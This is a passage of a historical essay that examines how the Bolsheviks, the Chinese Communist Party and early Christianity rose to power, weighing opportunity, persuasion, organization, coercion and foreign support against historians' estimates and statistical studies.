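Lenin returned to Petrograd on April 3 and presented his April Theses the next day. He opposed any support for the Provisional Government and called for an end to the war and the transfer of power to the soviets. Cliff describes Lenin as almost alone and speaking only for himself, and his party as bewildered. Eric Blanc argues that this exaggerates Lenin's break with the party's earlier position, because the Bolsheviks had already opposed the government in March and called for a revolutionary soviet regime. A party conference moved toward Lenin's position at the end of April, but four of the nine people it elected to the Central Committee were moderates who doubted that Russia was ready for socialism.

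The party was still a minority in the soviets, so Lenin told it to win over the majority by "patiently explaining" its policies, as Cliff puts it. The party offered immediate peace, land for the peasants, bread for the cities and power for the soviets. In May, Menshevik and Socialist Revolutionary leaders made the party's task easier by joining the Provisional Government, which kept fighting the war and put off both land reform and the election. People who were tired of waiting had few other parties to turn to.

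In early July armed soldiers and workers came out onto the streets of Petrograd to demand that the soviets take power. Years of frustration at the front and months of Bolshevik agitation contributed to the rising, but the party's Military Organization, which worked among the troops, encouraged it against the wishes of Lenin and the Central Committee. Western historians long treated the rising as a coup that Lenin had ordered and bungled. Alexander Rabinowitch (2010) originally believed something similar, but changed his mind after reading the party's minutes and newspapers. After the rising failed, the government accused Lenin of being a German agent and jailed other leading Bolsheviks, and Lenin went into hiding.

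The party recovered because its enemies made a mistake. In late August General Lavr Kornilov, the commander of the army, sent troops toward Petrograd to crush the left. Bolsheviks in the soviets helped organize the defense, railway workers blocked the trains, and agitators talked many of the soldiers out of advancing. The advance collapsed almost without fighting. The Bolsheviks had warned of a counterrevolution for months, and now they looked like the revolution's defenders. They soon won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets.

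### How the seizure worked

In mid-September, while hiding in Finland, Lenin wrote two letters demanding that the party overthrow the government at once. The Central Committee ignored him. Its members in Petrograd knew that workers and soldiers wanted a government of all the socialist parties, chosen through the soviets, and might not fight for the Bolsheviks alone. Rabinowitch concludes that a September rising would have failed worse than the July uprising. His judgment is counterfactual, but it rests on what party organizers were hearing in the factories and barracks.

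Lenin came back to Petrograd and argued in person for an armed rising on October 10. Ten of the twelve Central Committee members present voted to put one on the agenda. But local leaders found that the party was not ready and that most soldiers would not act before the Second Congress of Soviets, a national meeting due to open on October 25. So they took power from the government in steps they could describe as defending the soviets.

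The Bolsheviks took power through the Military Revolutionary Committee, which the Petrograd Soviet had set up on October 9 to monitor troop movements. The government wanted to send most of the garrison to the front, and the soldiers did not want to go. The Bolsheviks dominated the committee, but it acted in the name of the Soviet. From October 21 it sent commissars to the regiments and told the soldiers to obey only orders it had approved. Most units accepted, and the government lost control of the garrison with almost no shooting.

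Early on October 24 the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, tried to strike back by closing Bolshevik newspapers. The committee's troops reopened them and began to occupy key points in the city. By that night Kerensky's ministers had almost no one to defend them. Lenin got the open assault he had been demanding for over a month only then, before dawn on October 25. The committee's forces arrested the ministers in the Winter Palace the following night. In Moscow the Bolsheviks took power after about a week of street fighting.

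The government was already helpless when the Bolsheviks attacked it on the day the congress was to open. Rabinowitch argues that the delegates were arriving ready to form a coalition of socialist parties, in which moderates would have had a real say, and that Lenin wanted to prevent it. The attack did prevent it. The Mensheviks and most Socialist Revolutionaries walked out in protest, and even the Bolsheviks' closest allies, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, refused at first to join a government. This left Lenin at the head of an all-Bolshevik cabinet.

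### Was this a vanguard party at work?

In Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017), Rabinowitch says he thinks older Soviet and Western accounts of October were both wrong to portray the Bolsheviks as a tightly disciplined party. Soviet historians described a popular rising that Lenin and the party led brilliantly. Western historians more often described a coup by a small, authoritarian conspiracy with little popular support.

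His evidence is how the party acted at its turning points. In July, its Military Organization ignored the Central Committee. After that defeat, Lenin wanted to abandon the soviets and work through factory committees, but party leaders in Petrograd resisted because workers were attached to their soviets. In September they ignored him again. If members had obeyed as the vanguard model requires, they would have abandoned the soviets that later gave them power and attempted an uprising too early. Socialist Worker's *The party and the revolution* quotes Rabinowitch's book on October, which attributes much of the party's success to its "relatively democratic, tolerant and decentralized structure".

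Organization still mattered. In the introduction to the same book, which Resolute Reader (2025) quotes, Rabinowitch calls the Bolsheviks "doubtless more unified than any of their major rivals" and names this as a key factor in their effectiveness. The Socialist Revolutionaries were splitting in two that autumn. A party can argue constantly and still be better organized than its rivals, particularly if it has branches in factories and regiments that tell its leaders what people will support.

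Selznick's four tasks also fit October well. The Bolsheviks had access to the soviets, beat the moderates who led them, used the soviets' authority to make their own orders legitimate, and mobilized the garrison through a soviet committee. But they won control of the soviets openly, through elections, after their rivals had discredited themselves in office. The combat party of Selznick's theory, which forbids disputes over aims and insulates its members from outside opinion, would probably have done worse.

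### A quarter of the vote

The election for the Constituent Assembly, which the Bolsheviks had promised, began on November 12, less than three weeks after they took power. They let it go ahead partly because they hoped to win. Siegelbaum adds in *Constituent Assembly* that letting it go ahead gave them valuable time, since many of their opponents assumed the Bolshevik government was just another temporary one.

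The Bolsheviks won nearly a quarter of the vote, far less than the Socialist Revolutionaries and well short of the 37 percent that the Nazis got in July 1932. *Democratic Support for the Bolshevik Revolution* (Markevich and Castaneda Dower, 2020) compares results in more than 450 districts to see where the Bolshevik votes came from. Because parties ran different lists in different parts of the country, it compares only districts within the same constituency. It counts Bolshevik votes as a share of all adults old enough to vote, which came to 14.2 percent in the average district.

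Industrial workers were the party's natural supporters, but they made up only about 5.5 percent of voting-age adults in the average district. By the simplest estimate, each additional worker was associated with 0.37 additional Bolshevik votes. A second method, which used coal-bearing rock to predict where industry had developed, gave 2.5 votes per worker, but its margin of error was so wide that it shows little more than a positive link.

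The party also gained from two policies it announced as soon as it took power. One gave the landowners' estates to the peasants. The Bolsheviks had copied this policy from the Socialist Revolutionaries, although their own program called for nationalizing the land. They did better in districts with more private land to hand out. The other policy was peace. Their vote share was about four percentage points higher in districts with a garrison, and they also did better in districts with more military hospitals. The share of men away at war made no clear difference. The researchers calculate that the Bolshevik vote in the average district would have been 18 percent lower without estates to divide, and 21 percent lower without garrisons and hospitals.

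Like the local studies of Nazi campaigning, these correlations between districts don't show the effect of anything that moved the whole country at once. They still suggest that much of the party's appeal came from offering people what they already wanted. The Bolsheviks had not persuaded most peasants of socialism, and many of those who voted for land reform would have opposed what the party later did to their farms.

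The Assembly met on January 5, 1918, after troops had fired on a crowd demonstrating in its support. The Bolsheviks had come to power through bodies whose elections they won, but they had not won the Assembly's, and they closed it after a single session in which it refused to endorse their government. Gortfelder's *Toetus enamlusele Eestis novembrist 1917 jaanuarini 1918* (2023) recounts how they also cut short a second election that month in Estonia, where they had won about two-fifths of the vote in November.

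### Civil war

The Bolsheviks then kept power by force. In March 1918 they made peace with Germany by giving up vast western territories. Over the next three years they fought the Whites (armies mostly under former tsarist officers), rival socialists, national independence movements, peasant rebels and troops from several foreign countries. They had won by early 1921, after millions of people had died, most of them from hunger and disease.

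The Bolsheviks relied on coercion rather than volunteers and speeches to win the civil war. The Red Army conscripted men until it had about five million on its rolls, and it employed tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers. Armed detachments took grain from the peasants, and a new political police, the Cheka, imprisoned and shot opponents. The Bolsheviks also benefited from the weaknesses of the Whites, who operated from the edges of the country, coordinated poorly and frightened peasants who expected them to bring the landlords back.

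In 1920 Lenin tried to explain how a party with a minority of the vote could win such a war. As Markevich and Castaneda Dower summarize his argument, the Bolsheviks had the support of the industrial workers, much of the army and the places that mattered most, above all the two capitals. The election results support his point about geography, since the party did best in the industrial belt between Moscow and Petrograd and mostly stayed below 20 percent outside it. Its quarter of the vote would have helped it much less if spread evenly across Russia instead of concentrated around the main cities, railways and arms factories.

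The war also changed the party. Rabinowitch found that the Bolsheviks had no detailed plan for governing, and that their organization became more authoritarian as they dealt with one emergency after another. By 1920–21 it looked much more like Selznick's combat party than it had in 1917. The Communist International, which the Bolsheviks founded in 1919 to guide revolutionaries abroad, made democratic centralism a condition of membership. It therefore required foreign parties to adopt a stricter form of organization than the Bolsheviks had when they took power.

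### The five inputs

For the Bolsheviks, failure would have meant not taking power in 1917, or losing it before the end of the civil war.

The Bolsheviks could not have taken power without an opening, which the First World War provided. The historian Robert Service put it as "No First World War, no October Revolution". The war brought down the tsar, turned the Petrograd garrison against its officers and ruined the moderates who tried to keep fighting. Kornilov's failed coup then gave the party a second chance after its setback in July.

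Persuasion was necessary too, and it mattered more directly than in Germany. Without it the party would have had no majority in the Petrograd Soviet, no Military Revolutionary Committee and no support from the garrison. But the party mostly had to convince people who already wanted peace and land that it would deliver them. Organization was probably necessary, since a loose crowd of sympathizers could not have run the committee or held together after July. The party was large and quarrelsome, with roots in the factories and barracks, and strict obedience to Lenin might have ruined it.

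The Bolsheviks used little coercion in Petrograd in October 1917 but needed it from January 1918 onward. Whether they needed outside backing is less clear. No one in office handed them power the way Hindenburg handed it to Hitler, but historians still argue about how much German money they received and whether it mattered.

The Bolsheviks fit premise 1, a rise mainly by persuasion and organization, better than the Nazis do. The soldiers who took Petrograd for them had come over because of what the party said and how it worked among them, so the party had largely built the force it used in October. But its opportunity came from the war, which broke the Russian state. Without the war, the party might have stayed at the perhaps 24,000 members it had after fourteen years of work by professional revolutionaries.

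## How did the Chinese Communist Party go from about fifty members to ruling China?

After taking power in Russia, the Bolsheviks used the Communist International (Comintern) to help found parties like their own abroad. The Chinese Communist Party held its first congress in July 1921, mostly in Shanghai. About a dozen delegates attended, among them Mao Zedong, a 27-year-old schoolteacher from Hunan. The party had some fifty members, no army and no territory. It was nearly wiped out twice, but by 1949 it governed more than 500 million people.

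| Date | Party members |
|---|---|
| July 1921 | 50 to 57 |
| April 1927 | About 57,000 |
| End of 1927, after the Nationalist purge | Perhaps 10,000 |
| 1934, before the Long March | 300,000 to 411,000 |
| 1937, after the Long March | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| 1940 | About 800,000 |
| April 1945 | 1.2 million |
| October 1949 | About 4.5 million |

Most of these figures are the party's own counts. The figure for 1934 is the least certain. Party histories usually give 300,000, but *The Rise of the Chinese Communist Party* (Chen and Kung, 2024) uses party statistics that put it at 411,000.

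### Growth under Nationalist protection

In 1923 the Comintern pressed the Communists to join the Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang, as individuals while keeping their own organization. The Nationalists wanted to reunite a country divided among rival warlords, and the alliance brought them Soviet aid. The Communists gained access to a far larger party, including its new military academy, but still had fewer than a thousand members in January 1925. That May, police under British command shot protesters in Shanghai, and strikes spread through the cities. Communists who were already organizing workers recruited thousands of them.

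Esherick (1995), in *Ten Theses on the Chinese Revolution*, argues that the party could reach 57,000 members only under its ally's "protective wing". He also credits Comintern agents with pushing Chinese intellectuals to move from Marxist study groups to organizing workers and peasants.

The alliance also limited what the party could do. Peasant associations were attacking landlords in the south, and Mao wanted to push them further. According to DeMare's *Land Wars*, he lost the argument at a meeting in December 1926 to the party leader, Chen Duxiu, who had Comintern orders to keep the Nationalists friendly. Four months later, in April 1927, the Nationalist commander, Chiang Kai-shek, turned on the Communists anyway. His soldiers and allied gangsters killed party members and trade unionists in Shanghai, and the purge spread to other cities. The party had organized many workers but had almost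 no soldiers of its own.

### Villages, taxes and an army

Communists who escaped to the hills began building an army. In 1931 they proclaimed a Chinese Soviet Republic in the southern province of Jiangxi, with its own taxes, courts and secret police. Under its land law, the republic took landlords' fields without compensation and divided them among poorer families by household size. Having given poor peasants land, the party could ask them for grain and recruits.

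The party had little land to take. Landlords in neighboring Fujian owned on average about an acre and a quarter per family member. Once the party divided the large holdings, it started searching for hidden landlords and "rich peasants", a search that threatened families only slightly better off than their neighbors.

The base survived four Nationalist offensives. In the fifth, the Nationalists surrounded it with blockhouses, and in October 1934 the Red Army broke out and began the retreat known as the Long March. Esherick gives the usual figures, which are that 86,000 people set out and fewer than 4,000 of them reached Shaanxi, in the northwest, with Mao a year later. Other Communist armies marched separately and joined them. Deaths on the march explain only part of the fall in membership, because the party also lost the bases and urban networks it left behind.

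### A kidnapping and an invasion

In 1936 the Red Army had about 20,000 men in one of the poorest parts of China, surrounded by more than 300,000 hostile troops. Comintern money helped feed them. Iwatani's *How the War with Japan Saved the Chinese Communist Party* describes their truce with Zhang Xueliang, one of the generals Chiang had sent to destroy them. Japan had seized Zhang's native Manchuria in 1931, and he wanted to fight the Japanese instead. In December he kidnapped Chiang in Xi'an and held him until Chiang agreed to halt the civil war. A retired party official told Esherick that the revolution in the area could not have survived without the kidnapping, and Esherick's own research supported this view.

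Japan launched a full invasion of China in July 1937. Chiang legalized the Communist Party and let its army fight under its own commanders. Chiang's forces did most of the conventional fighting, lost the coast and the main cities, and retreated to the southwest. The Japanese held the railways and towns but had too few men to govern the villages between them. In Shanxi province they had troops in only 20 of 105 counties. Chen and Kung report that the party had fewer than 100 registered members in Shanxi before the invasion and more than 50,000 by the end of 1939.

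Organizers often arrived in small teams with local connections. They set up a militia and associations for peasants, women and young people, then chose the most active villagers for a party branch. Since the party now wanted landlords to join the resistance, it reduced rents and interest instead of confiscating land. According to Koss's *Where the Party Rules*, the Communists set up full governments behind Japanese lines, and many of these lasted until 1949.

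In 1940 the party attacked railways and garrisons across the north. Japanese reprisals, which included burning whole villages, cut its forces and territory by roughly half. Its leaders also worried about the hundreds of thousands of new members they hardly knew. In 1942 they began a "rectification" campaign, run from their capital, Yan'an. Cadres studied set texts, wrote accounts of their own lives and failings, and criticized one another in meetings. Kang Sheng, a security chief who had spent years in Moscow, turned part of the campaign into a hunt for spies that relied on forced confessions. The campaign left Mao without serious rivals and trained cadres to run scattered bases in the same way. The party was now closer to the combat party of Selznick's theory than the Bolsheviks had been in 1917.

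Strict discipline could also do great harm. Esherick found that guerrillas in northern Shaanxi did well only after 1933, when an arrest and a defection destroyed the provincial party office that had been ordering them to attack cities. In 1935, envoys from the party center arrested the guerrillas' leader, Liu Zhidan, executed some of his followers and almost ruined the guerrillas' base before Mao's army arrived and stopped them.

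### Nationalism, reform or organization?

Historians agree that the party began to grow rapidly during the war. Dorris's *Peasant Mobilization in North China and the Origins of Yenan Communism* calls the summer of 1937 "the watershed". Historians disagree about why peasants supported the party.

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson argued in 1962 that Japanese violence had turned villagers who cared little about China as a nation into nationalists, and that the Communists were there to lead them. *Re-reading Chalmers Johnson* (2010) explains that he expressly rejected the idea that the party had won by appealing to poor peasants as a class. The party's history gave his argument good support. The party had preached class revolution in Jiangxi and lost, and it then grew at least thirtyfold during the war with Japan, when it played class revolution down.

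Mark Selden replied in 1971 with a study of the region around Yan'an. *Theories of the Chinese Revolution* (2009) describes his account as a class-conflict model, in which the party won peasants over by dealing with their poverty and exploitation. Johnson's theory doesn't easily explain Yan'an, where the party became firmly established even though the Japanese never occupied it. But Selden's study is hard to generalize from, because most of the party's wartime growth happened elsewhere, behind Japanese lines.

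A third group of historians doubts that peasants would have done much without the party, whatever their grievances. *Understanding the Chinese Revolution* (2014) summarizes the French historian Lucien Bianco's view that rural conditions had made peasants ready for revolution, but that the party had to mobilize them. Later local studies went further. Chen Yung-fa, using internal party documents on eastern and central China, found that cadres carefully staged confrontations with landlords, which left the villagers who took part in need of the party's protection. Esherick concludes from this research that popular support was always the product of "painstaking efforts" by party members. The peasants he interviewed had not started out as believers. One had joined the Red Army in 1935 because it was the fashion and others because it fed them, and their commitment grew after they joined.

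These explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest. A villager might hate the Japanese, welcome a lower rent and be afraid to refuse the militia. Coercion is the hardest to measure because people under the party's armed control had good reason to look enthusiastic.

### A test along the edge of the occupation

Chen and Kung tested Johnson's argument statistically. They compared counties just inside the 1940 boundary of Japanese-occupied China with counties just outside it. Battles between the Japanese and the Nationalists had set that boundary, with little Communist involvement. Counties on the two sides were similar in terrain, crops, land tax and the share of farmers who rented their land.

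Within 100 kilometers of the line, the occupied counties had:

- 3.4 percent more wartime recruits, relative to population, who later rose to colonel or above
- a chance of having a county party committee by the end of 1940 that was about 10 percentage points higher
- guerrilla forces about 23 percent larger.

Before the war, the party had been no stronger on one side of the line than on the other. The result also held, with smaller effects, along a stretch where the line followed a flood. The Nationalists had caused the flood in 1938 by breaching a Yellow River dike to stop the Japanese advance. The flood killed several hundred thousand Chinese people. Chen and Kung's published 2026 version reaches the same conclusions.

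This is good evidence that occupation helped the party, but weaker evidence that nationalism was the reason. The party grew most where the Japanese had left garrison duty to "puppet troops", poorly motivated Chinese soldiers who served them, and less where Nationalist guerrillas had stayed behind. The same pattern would appear if the party had simply gone where nobody could stop it. The better evidence for Johnson's argument is that recruits and guerrilla forces increased more in occupied counties where the Japanese had killed or raped more civilians, although party committees did not.

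Evidence from 93 counties in central China supports Johnson's argument less well. When the Japanese occupied a county seat, the odds of Communist control the next year were about two and a half times higher, but the party was no more likely to gain control where it had led more fighting against the Japanese. It also did no better where more farmers were tenants, which is evidence against the simplest version of the class explanation.

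### Manchuria and the civil war

By August 1945 the Communists ruled about 100 million people and had an army of more than a million. Chiang's army was still over three times as large, but eight years of war had badly damaged his government. It had lost the coast's tax revenue and printed money to replace it, which drove prices in 1945 to more than two thousand times their prewar level. A Japanese offensive in 1944 had also broken many of his armies, and the Communists moved into some of the territory those armies lost.

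The Soviet Union invaded Manchuria, China's main center of heavy industry, in the last days of the war. The Communists ordered troops there on August 11. Stalin had signed a treaty with Chiang, and Soviet commanders sometimes made the Communists leave the big cities, but they also obstructed the Nationalists' return and let the Communists take weapons from Japanese depots. These included many rifles and machine guns, as well as artillery, which a guerrilla army could not make for itself, though historians still dispute the quantities. Iwatani attributes the party's strong position in Manchuria largely to Soviet support and protection. When Soviet forces left in the spring of 1946, the Communists had a large base there with a friendly border behind it.

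The United States also helped the Nationalists, carrying their troops north by air and sea and giving them far more money and equipment than Moscow gave the Communists. Full-scale civil war resumed in 1946, and by March 1947 the Nationalists had captured even Yan'an. But holding so many cities tied down their soldiers in garrisons that depended on vulnerable railways.

In the countryside the party went back to confiscating land, often at mass meetings where villagers beat or killed landlords. Families who had taken a landlord's fields had reason to fear a Nationalist victory, and the party drew on them for soldiers and porters. In the cities, inflation wiped out the value of the salaries of the officials, teachers and officers Chiang relied on. The Nationalists introduced a new currency in August 1948, at one new yuan for three million old ones, but it was soon nearly worthless too.

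Three campaigns then decided the war in less than five months. Between September and November 1948 the Communists took the rest of Manchuria and eliminated an army of more than 400,000. Over the winter they eliminated another half a million troops north of the Yangtze River, while several million peasants hauled supplies for the Communist forces, many with handcarts and wheelbarrows. Beijing's garrison surrendered in January 1949. Hundreds of thousands of captured Nationalist soldiers fought for the Communists during the war. Mao proclaimed the People's Republic on October 1, 1949, and Chiang's government fled to Taiwan.

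### What the party could not have done without

The party almost certainly could not have taken power without Japan's invasion, for which Mao later sarcastically thanked the Japanese. By 1936 the party had tried urban organizing, land reform and guerrilla war, and it was down to a few tens of thousands of members in a corner of the northwest.

The case for organization is stronger here than in Germany or Russia, because a rival had the same opportunity. Nationalist guerrillas could also have organized the villages behind Japanese lines, but in most places they didn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the Nationalists had to bear the main Japanese attack while the Communists mostly avoided it. Persuasion was probably necessary as well, both with Zhang's officers and in the villages, but it usually came with land, lower rents or armed protection, and historians have no good way to separate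 the effects.

Coercion was indispensable from 1927 on. The Communists lost their urban movement because they had no army, and they later won China by military force. They had raised most of their army themselves, so their ability to coerce came largely from their own organizing.

Outside backing mattered most at the start and the end. The party depended on Nationalist protection while it grew to its first 57,000 members, and later on the Soviet army for its base in Manchuria. It might still have won without Manchuria, given how fast Chiang's government was failing, but the war would probably have taken longer. Premise 1, a rise mainly by persuasion and organization, fits the Chinese Communists about as well as the Bolsheviks, because both built most of the force they used but needed a foreign war to give them the chance to take power.

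## How did Christianity become the religion of the Roman state?

Unlike the Chinese Communists, the early Christians never raised an army, but their religion became the official religion of the Roman Empire. It began around the year 30, when some followers of Jesus of Nazareth, whom a Roman governor had just executed, came to believe that he had risen from the dead. The emperor Constantine began to favor their religion in 312, and in 380 the emperor Theodosius ordered his subjects to follow it. Christianity's success in winning millions of followers doesn't necessarily explain why the state adopted it.

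### What the numbers rest on

No Roman census of Christians survives, and the figures in ancient books are unreliable. The Acts of the Apostles, the New Testament's history of the first Christians, reports 5,000 believers in Jerusalem soon after the crucifixion, when the city probably had no more than 20,000 inhabitants. The sociologist Rodney Stark dismisses such figures as rhetoric in *Conversion and Christian Growth*, the first chapter of *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He notes that modern figures can be just as bad. In 1984 a Toronto magazine claimed that the city had 10,000 Hare Krishnas, but researchers who checked found 80.

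General remarks by ancient writers don't help much either. Around 112 Pliny, a governor in northern Asia Minor, complained that Christianity had infected villages as well as cities. More than a century later the Christian scholar Origen admitted that Christians were still only a small part of the population.

The nearest thing to data comes from Egypt, where the dry climate preserved everyday documents on papyrus. Roger Bagnall estimated the Christian share of the population from the number of people with recognizably Christian names. His results, listed in Evangelical Textual Criticism's *Christianization of Egypt* (2009), include 2.4 percent for the year 274, 13.5 percent for 275, 18 percent for 313, 50 percent for 318 and 78 percent for 353. The individual figures are unreliable, since the real share can't have risen more than fivefold in one year. Bagnall also revised the pace of growth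 after just one document was redated, according to *How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt?* (Depauw and Clarysse, 2013). His figures still suggest that Christians went from a small minority to a majority in Egypt within about a century.

### Three growth curves

Stark showed that steady growth could have produced so many Christians without the mass conversions that earlier historians thought necessary. He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and about 6 million in 300, a tenth of the empire's 60 million people. That requires growth of about 40 percent a decade, after replacing those who died, since 1,000 × 1.4²⁶ is about 6.3 million. Stark found this rate plausible because the Mormon church had grown about as fast.

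The 40 percent growth rate follows from two guesses, about the number of Christians at the start and at the end, so it isn't a finding about the ancient world. It also can't have lasted, because it would have produced about 180 million Christians by 400, three times the population of the empire.

Bart Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity, revised the model in *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018). He starts with about twenty people in the year 30 and lets growth slow in stages:

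- 300 percent a decade until 60, which means quadrupling: 20 × 4³ = 1,280
- 60 percent a decade until 100: 1,280 × 1.6⁴ ≈ 8,400
- 34 percent a decade until 300: 8,400 × 1.34²⁰ ≈ 2.9 million
- 26 percent a decade until 400: 2.9 million × 1.26¹⁰ ≈ 29.5 million, or half the empire.

*Subexponential growth of early Christianity* (Lucero, 2021) replaces the stages with a smooth curve on which the growth rate falls throughout, from 910 percent in the first decade to 21 percent in the last. The curve is ln *N* = 0.731 √(*t* − 30) + 3.008, where *N* is the number of Christians in year *t*.

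| Year | Stark | Ehrman | Lucero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 80 | 200 |
| 60 | 1,960 | 1,280 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 7,500 | 8,400 | 9,200 |
| 200 | 218,000 | 157,000 | 280,000 |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 2.9 million | 3.4 million |
| 400 | 182 million | 29.5 million | 26.1 million |

Lucero fitted the curve to four of Ehrman's estimates, so its agreement with Ehrman's numbers doesn't confirm them. But the required growth rate doesn't depend much on the starting number. Ehrman calculates in *Playing with the Numbers of Christians* that going from 20 people to 6 million by 312 requires growth of 56 percent a decade, and that starting with 40 people only lowers this to just under 53 percent.

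On any of these curves, there were very few Christians in the religion's first century. Keith Hopkins, a historian of Rome, pointed out that this meant small, scattered congregations that were often at odds. Ehrman's *How Many Churches How Many Letters* builds on this by imagining 200 Christians in Rome in the year 120. They would have needed four or five houses to meet in, since the first known church building dates from about 250. Membership lists suggest that other ancient religious groups were similar in size. Bible Odyssey's *Early Christ Groups* puts their average at 30 members and suggests 15 to 35 for Christian groups.

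### How people joined

In the early 1960s, Stark followed the first American members of the Unification Church, a new religion from Korea, as they recruited others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first missionary converted her landlady, then two of the landlady's friends, then the friends' husbands and the husbands' coworkers. When Stark arrived, the group had never converted a stranger. Similarly, about one in a thousand of Mormon missionaries' door-to-door calls led to a conversion, compared with half of first meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

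Stark concluded that people convert when their ties to members come to outweigh their ties to everyone else, and that they often learn to care about the doctrine afterwards. If early Christianity spread this way, ordinary members did more of the persuading than famous preachers. Kloppenborg (2020), in *Recruitment to Elective Cults*, agrees that the religion spread through social networks but argues that contact alone was not enough. People could lose their standing with family and neighbors by joining, so someone had to persuade them that it was worth it.

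The ancient evidence for who these friends and relatives were is poor. Stark thought that Greek-speaking Jews outside Palestine supplied many early converts, but *How many Jews became Christian* (Sim, 2005) argues that the movement never had more than 1,000 Jewish members in the first century. Stark also thought that more women than men joined, and that they then converted their husbands. Part of his evidence was an inventory of a North African church's property, made in 303, that listed 82 women's tunics and 16 men's. The historian Michele Salzman examined about 400 Roman aristocrats of the fourth century and found few mixed marriages, few wives who converted their husbands, and about as many male converts as female. Her sample covers one class in one period, but it is much better evidence than the inventory. Ehrman reports that specialists in early Christianity complained of Stark's "uncritical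 use of ancient sources", and he himself values the book mainly for its arithmetic.

Stark's argument about births has a similar weakness. Christians condemned abortion and the common practice of abandoning unwanted babies, so they may have raised more children than their neighbors. But the population of the empire held steady or grew slowly for centuries, which means pagans can't have been as childless as Stark's sources describe. Births alone could not have produced much growth in any case. If they added 5 percent a decade, a figure the historian Adam Schor uses to illustrate Stark's model, 1,000 Christians in the year 40 would have become only about 3,600 by 300.

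Care for the sick is the most disputed of Stark's explanations. He argued that during the great epidemics of the 160s and 250s, simple nursing kept more Christians alive and impressed the pagans who saw it. Ehrman, in *Superior Health Care as an Explanation for the Spread of Christianity*, calls the idea that better care explains the church's growth "almost certainly wrong" and says he knows of no evidence that it attracted converts. The bishop Eusebius does describe Christians feeding the hungry and burying the dead during a famine and plague around 312, and says everyone praised their God for it. But Eusebius was writing to praise his own church, and people could praise its God without converting. The episode also came too late to explain the growth before Constantine.

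Another explanation is that Christianity took worshippers away from other gods. Someone who joined the cult of Mithras went on sacrificing to Jupiter, whereas a Christian was supposed to stop, so every convert weakened the old cults. The historian Ramsay MacMullen thought that converts did stop. *Abandon and Replace* argues that most people who turned to Christ in the early centuries probably kept their Roman gods too. It cites Bishop Cyprian's complaint that most Christians were willing to sacrifice when the emperor Decius ordered everyone to do so in 250. This is limited evidence, because Christians threatened with punishment may have sacrificed unwillingly. Still, if many believers worshipped several gods, exclusive commitment was partly an ideal of the clergy, and the totals in the growth models include many people whom a strict bishop would not have counted.

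Bishops set Christianity apart from its rivals. They led the congregations in their cities, controlled common funds, and wrote to one another across the empire. *Bremmer on Early Christianity* (Hurtado, 2011) quotes the historian Jan Bremmer's observation that followers of Isis or Mithras show no sign of feeling connected to fellow believers elsewhere. Christians did feel connected, and they kept in touch through letters and travelers. A traveling teacher could expect a bed and a meal from strangers, and by Cyprian's time the bishop might pay for them. A congregation that lost its leaders in a persecution could also turn to other congregations for help.

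Population totals can't show which of these mechanisms mattered most. *The amazing growth of the early church* (Dreyer, 2012) describes three of Schor's models of the Christian population in 350. If clergy and traveling healers did the converting, at 10 to 25 people each a year, there would have been 15.8 million Christians. Conversion through ordinary social contact gives 20.2 million, and Stark's combination of births and conversions gives 33.9 million. Schor offered the models as thought experiments, and the evidence is too thin to rule any of them out.

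### From Constantine to Theodosius

In 303 the emperor Diocletian began the empire's worst persecution of Christians. His successor Galerius ended it in 311 with an edict in which he conceded that most of them had refused to return to the old gods.

Several emperors were by then competing for power. Constantine, who ruled Britain, Gaul and Spain, invaded Italy in 312 and defeated his rival Maxentius outside Rome. He credited the Christian God with the victory. The next year he and Licinius, his ally in the east, granted everyone freedom of worship and ordered anyone holding confiscated church property to return it. Constantine exempted the clergy from taxes and paid for large churches. Bishops, who already ran their congregations' charity, now had far more money to spend on it and could intervene with officials on people's behalf. In 324 Constantine defeated Licinius too, which gave the church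 a patron who ruled the whole empire.

Constantine's successors were less tolerant. His son Constantius II made sacrifice to the gods a capital crime in 356, though officials seldom enforced the law. The emperor Julian tried to restore the old cults from 361, but he died on campaign in Persia after less than two years. In 380 Theodosius commanded all his subjects to hold the faith that the bishops of Rome and Alexandria taught. He was mainly targeting Christians who disagreed with those bishops about whether Christ was fully God. In 391 and 392 he turned to pagan worship, banning sacrifice, closing the temples to worshippers, and finally forbidding even incense and wine offerings at household shrines. Fifth-century emperors barred pagans from government service, and in the sixth century Justinian ordered the remaining pagans to accept baptism. Emperors probably kept issuing such laws because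 some people disobeyed the earlier ones.

### Did Constantine's choice matter?

Christians were probably too few in 312 for their numbers to explain why Constantine embraced the church, as Stark thought they did. Stark's own figures put them at about a tenth of the population, and Ehrman's at about a twentieth. They were most numerous in the east and in North Africa, which Constantine did not yet rule when he marched on Rome, and few of his soldiers were Christians. A ruler who merely wanted to avoid trouble could have tolerated them, as Maxentius had done. But growth had made the church hard to destroy and useful to an ally. No other cult could have offered Constantine an organization with a respected local leader in most of the empire's important cities.

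Ehrman claims that Constantine's conversion had no noticeable effect on the rate of Christianity's growth. Lucero supports him because one curve covers all four centuries with no extra factor after 312. This argument is nearly circular, since the curve is based on Ehrman's estimates, none of which falls between 300 and 400. Still, a simple calculation makes the claim plausible. If growth had continued at 34 percent a decade after 300, slowing only as fewer people remained to convert, Christians would have gone from about 5 percent of the empire to about half of it by 400, which is what Ehrman assumes happened. But if growth had been about to stall in 312, the same totals would mean that imperial favor made a great difference.

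In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin fitted an S-shaped curve to Bagnall's Egyptian figures and found that it also matched a separate set of data, the share of Christians among high Roman officials between 324 and 455. The match is striking, but emperors appointed those officials, and every emperor in those years except Julian was a Christian. The officials' religion therefore can't show how Christianity would have fared without imperial favor.

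The case for Constantine's importance is much stronger for Christianity's official status. In the neighboring Persian Empire, Christians also became a large minority with their own bishops, but no Persian king converted, and Zoroastrianism remained the state religion until the Arab conquest in the seventh century. The kings of Armenia and of Aksum, in what is now Ethiopia, did convert in the fourth century, and Christianity became the royal religion while most of their subjects probably still worshipped older gods. In these cases, Christianity's official status depended on the ruler's conversion rather than on the number of Christians.

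### Which inputs were necessary

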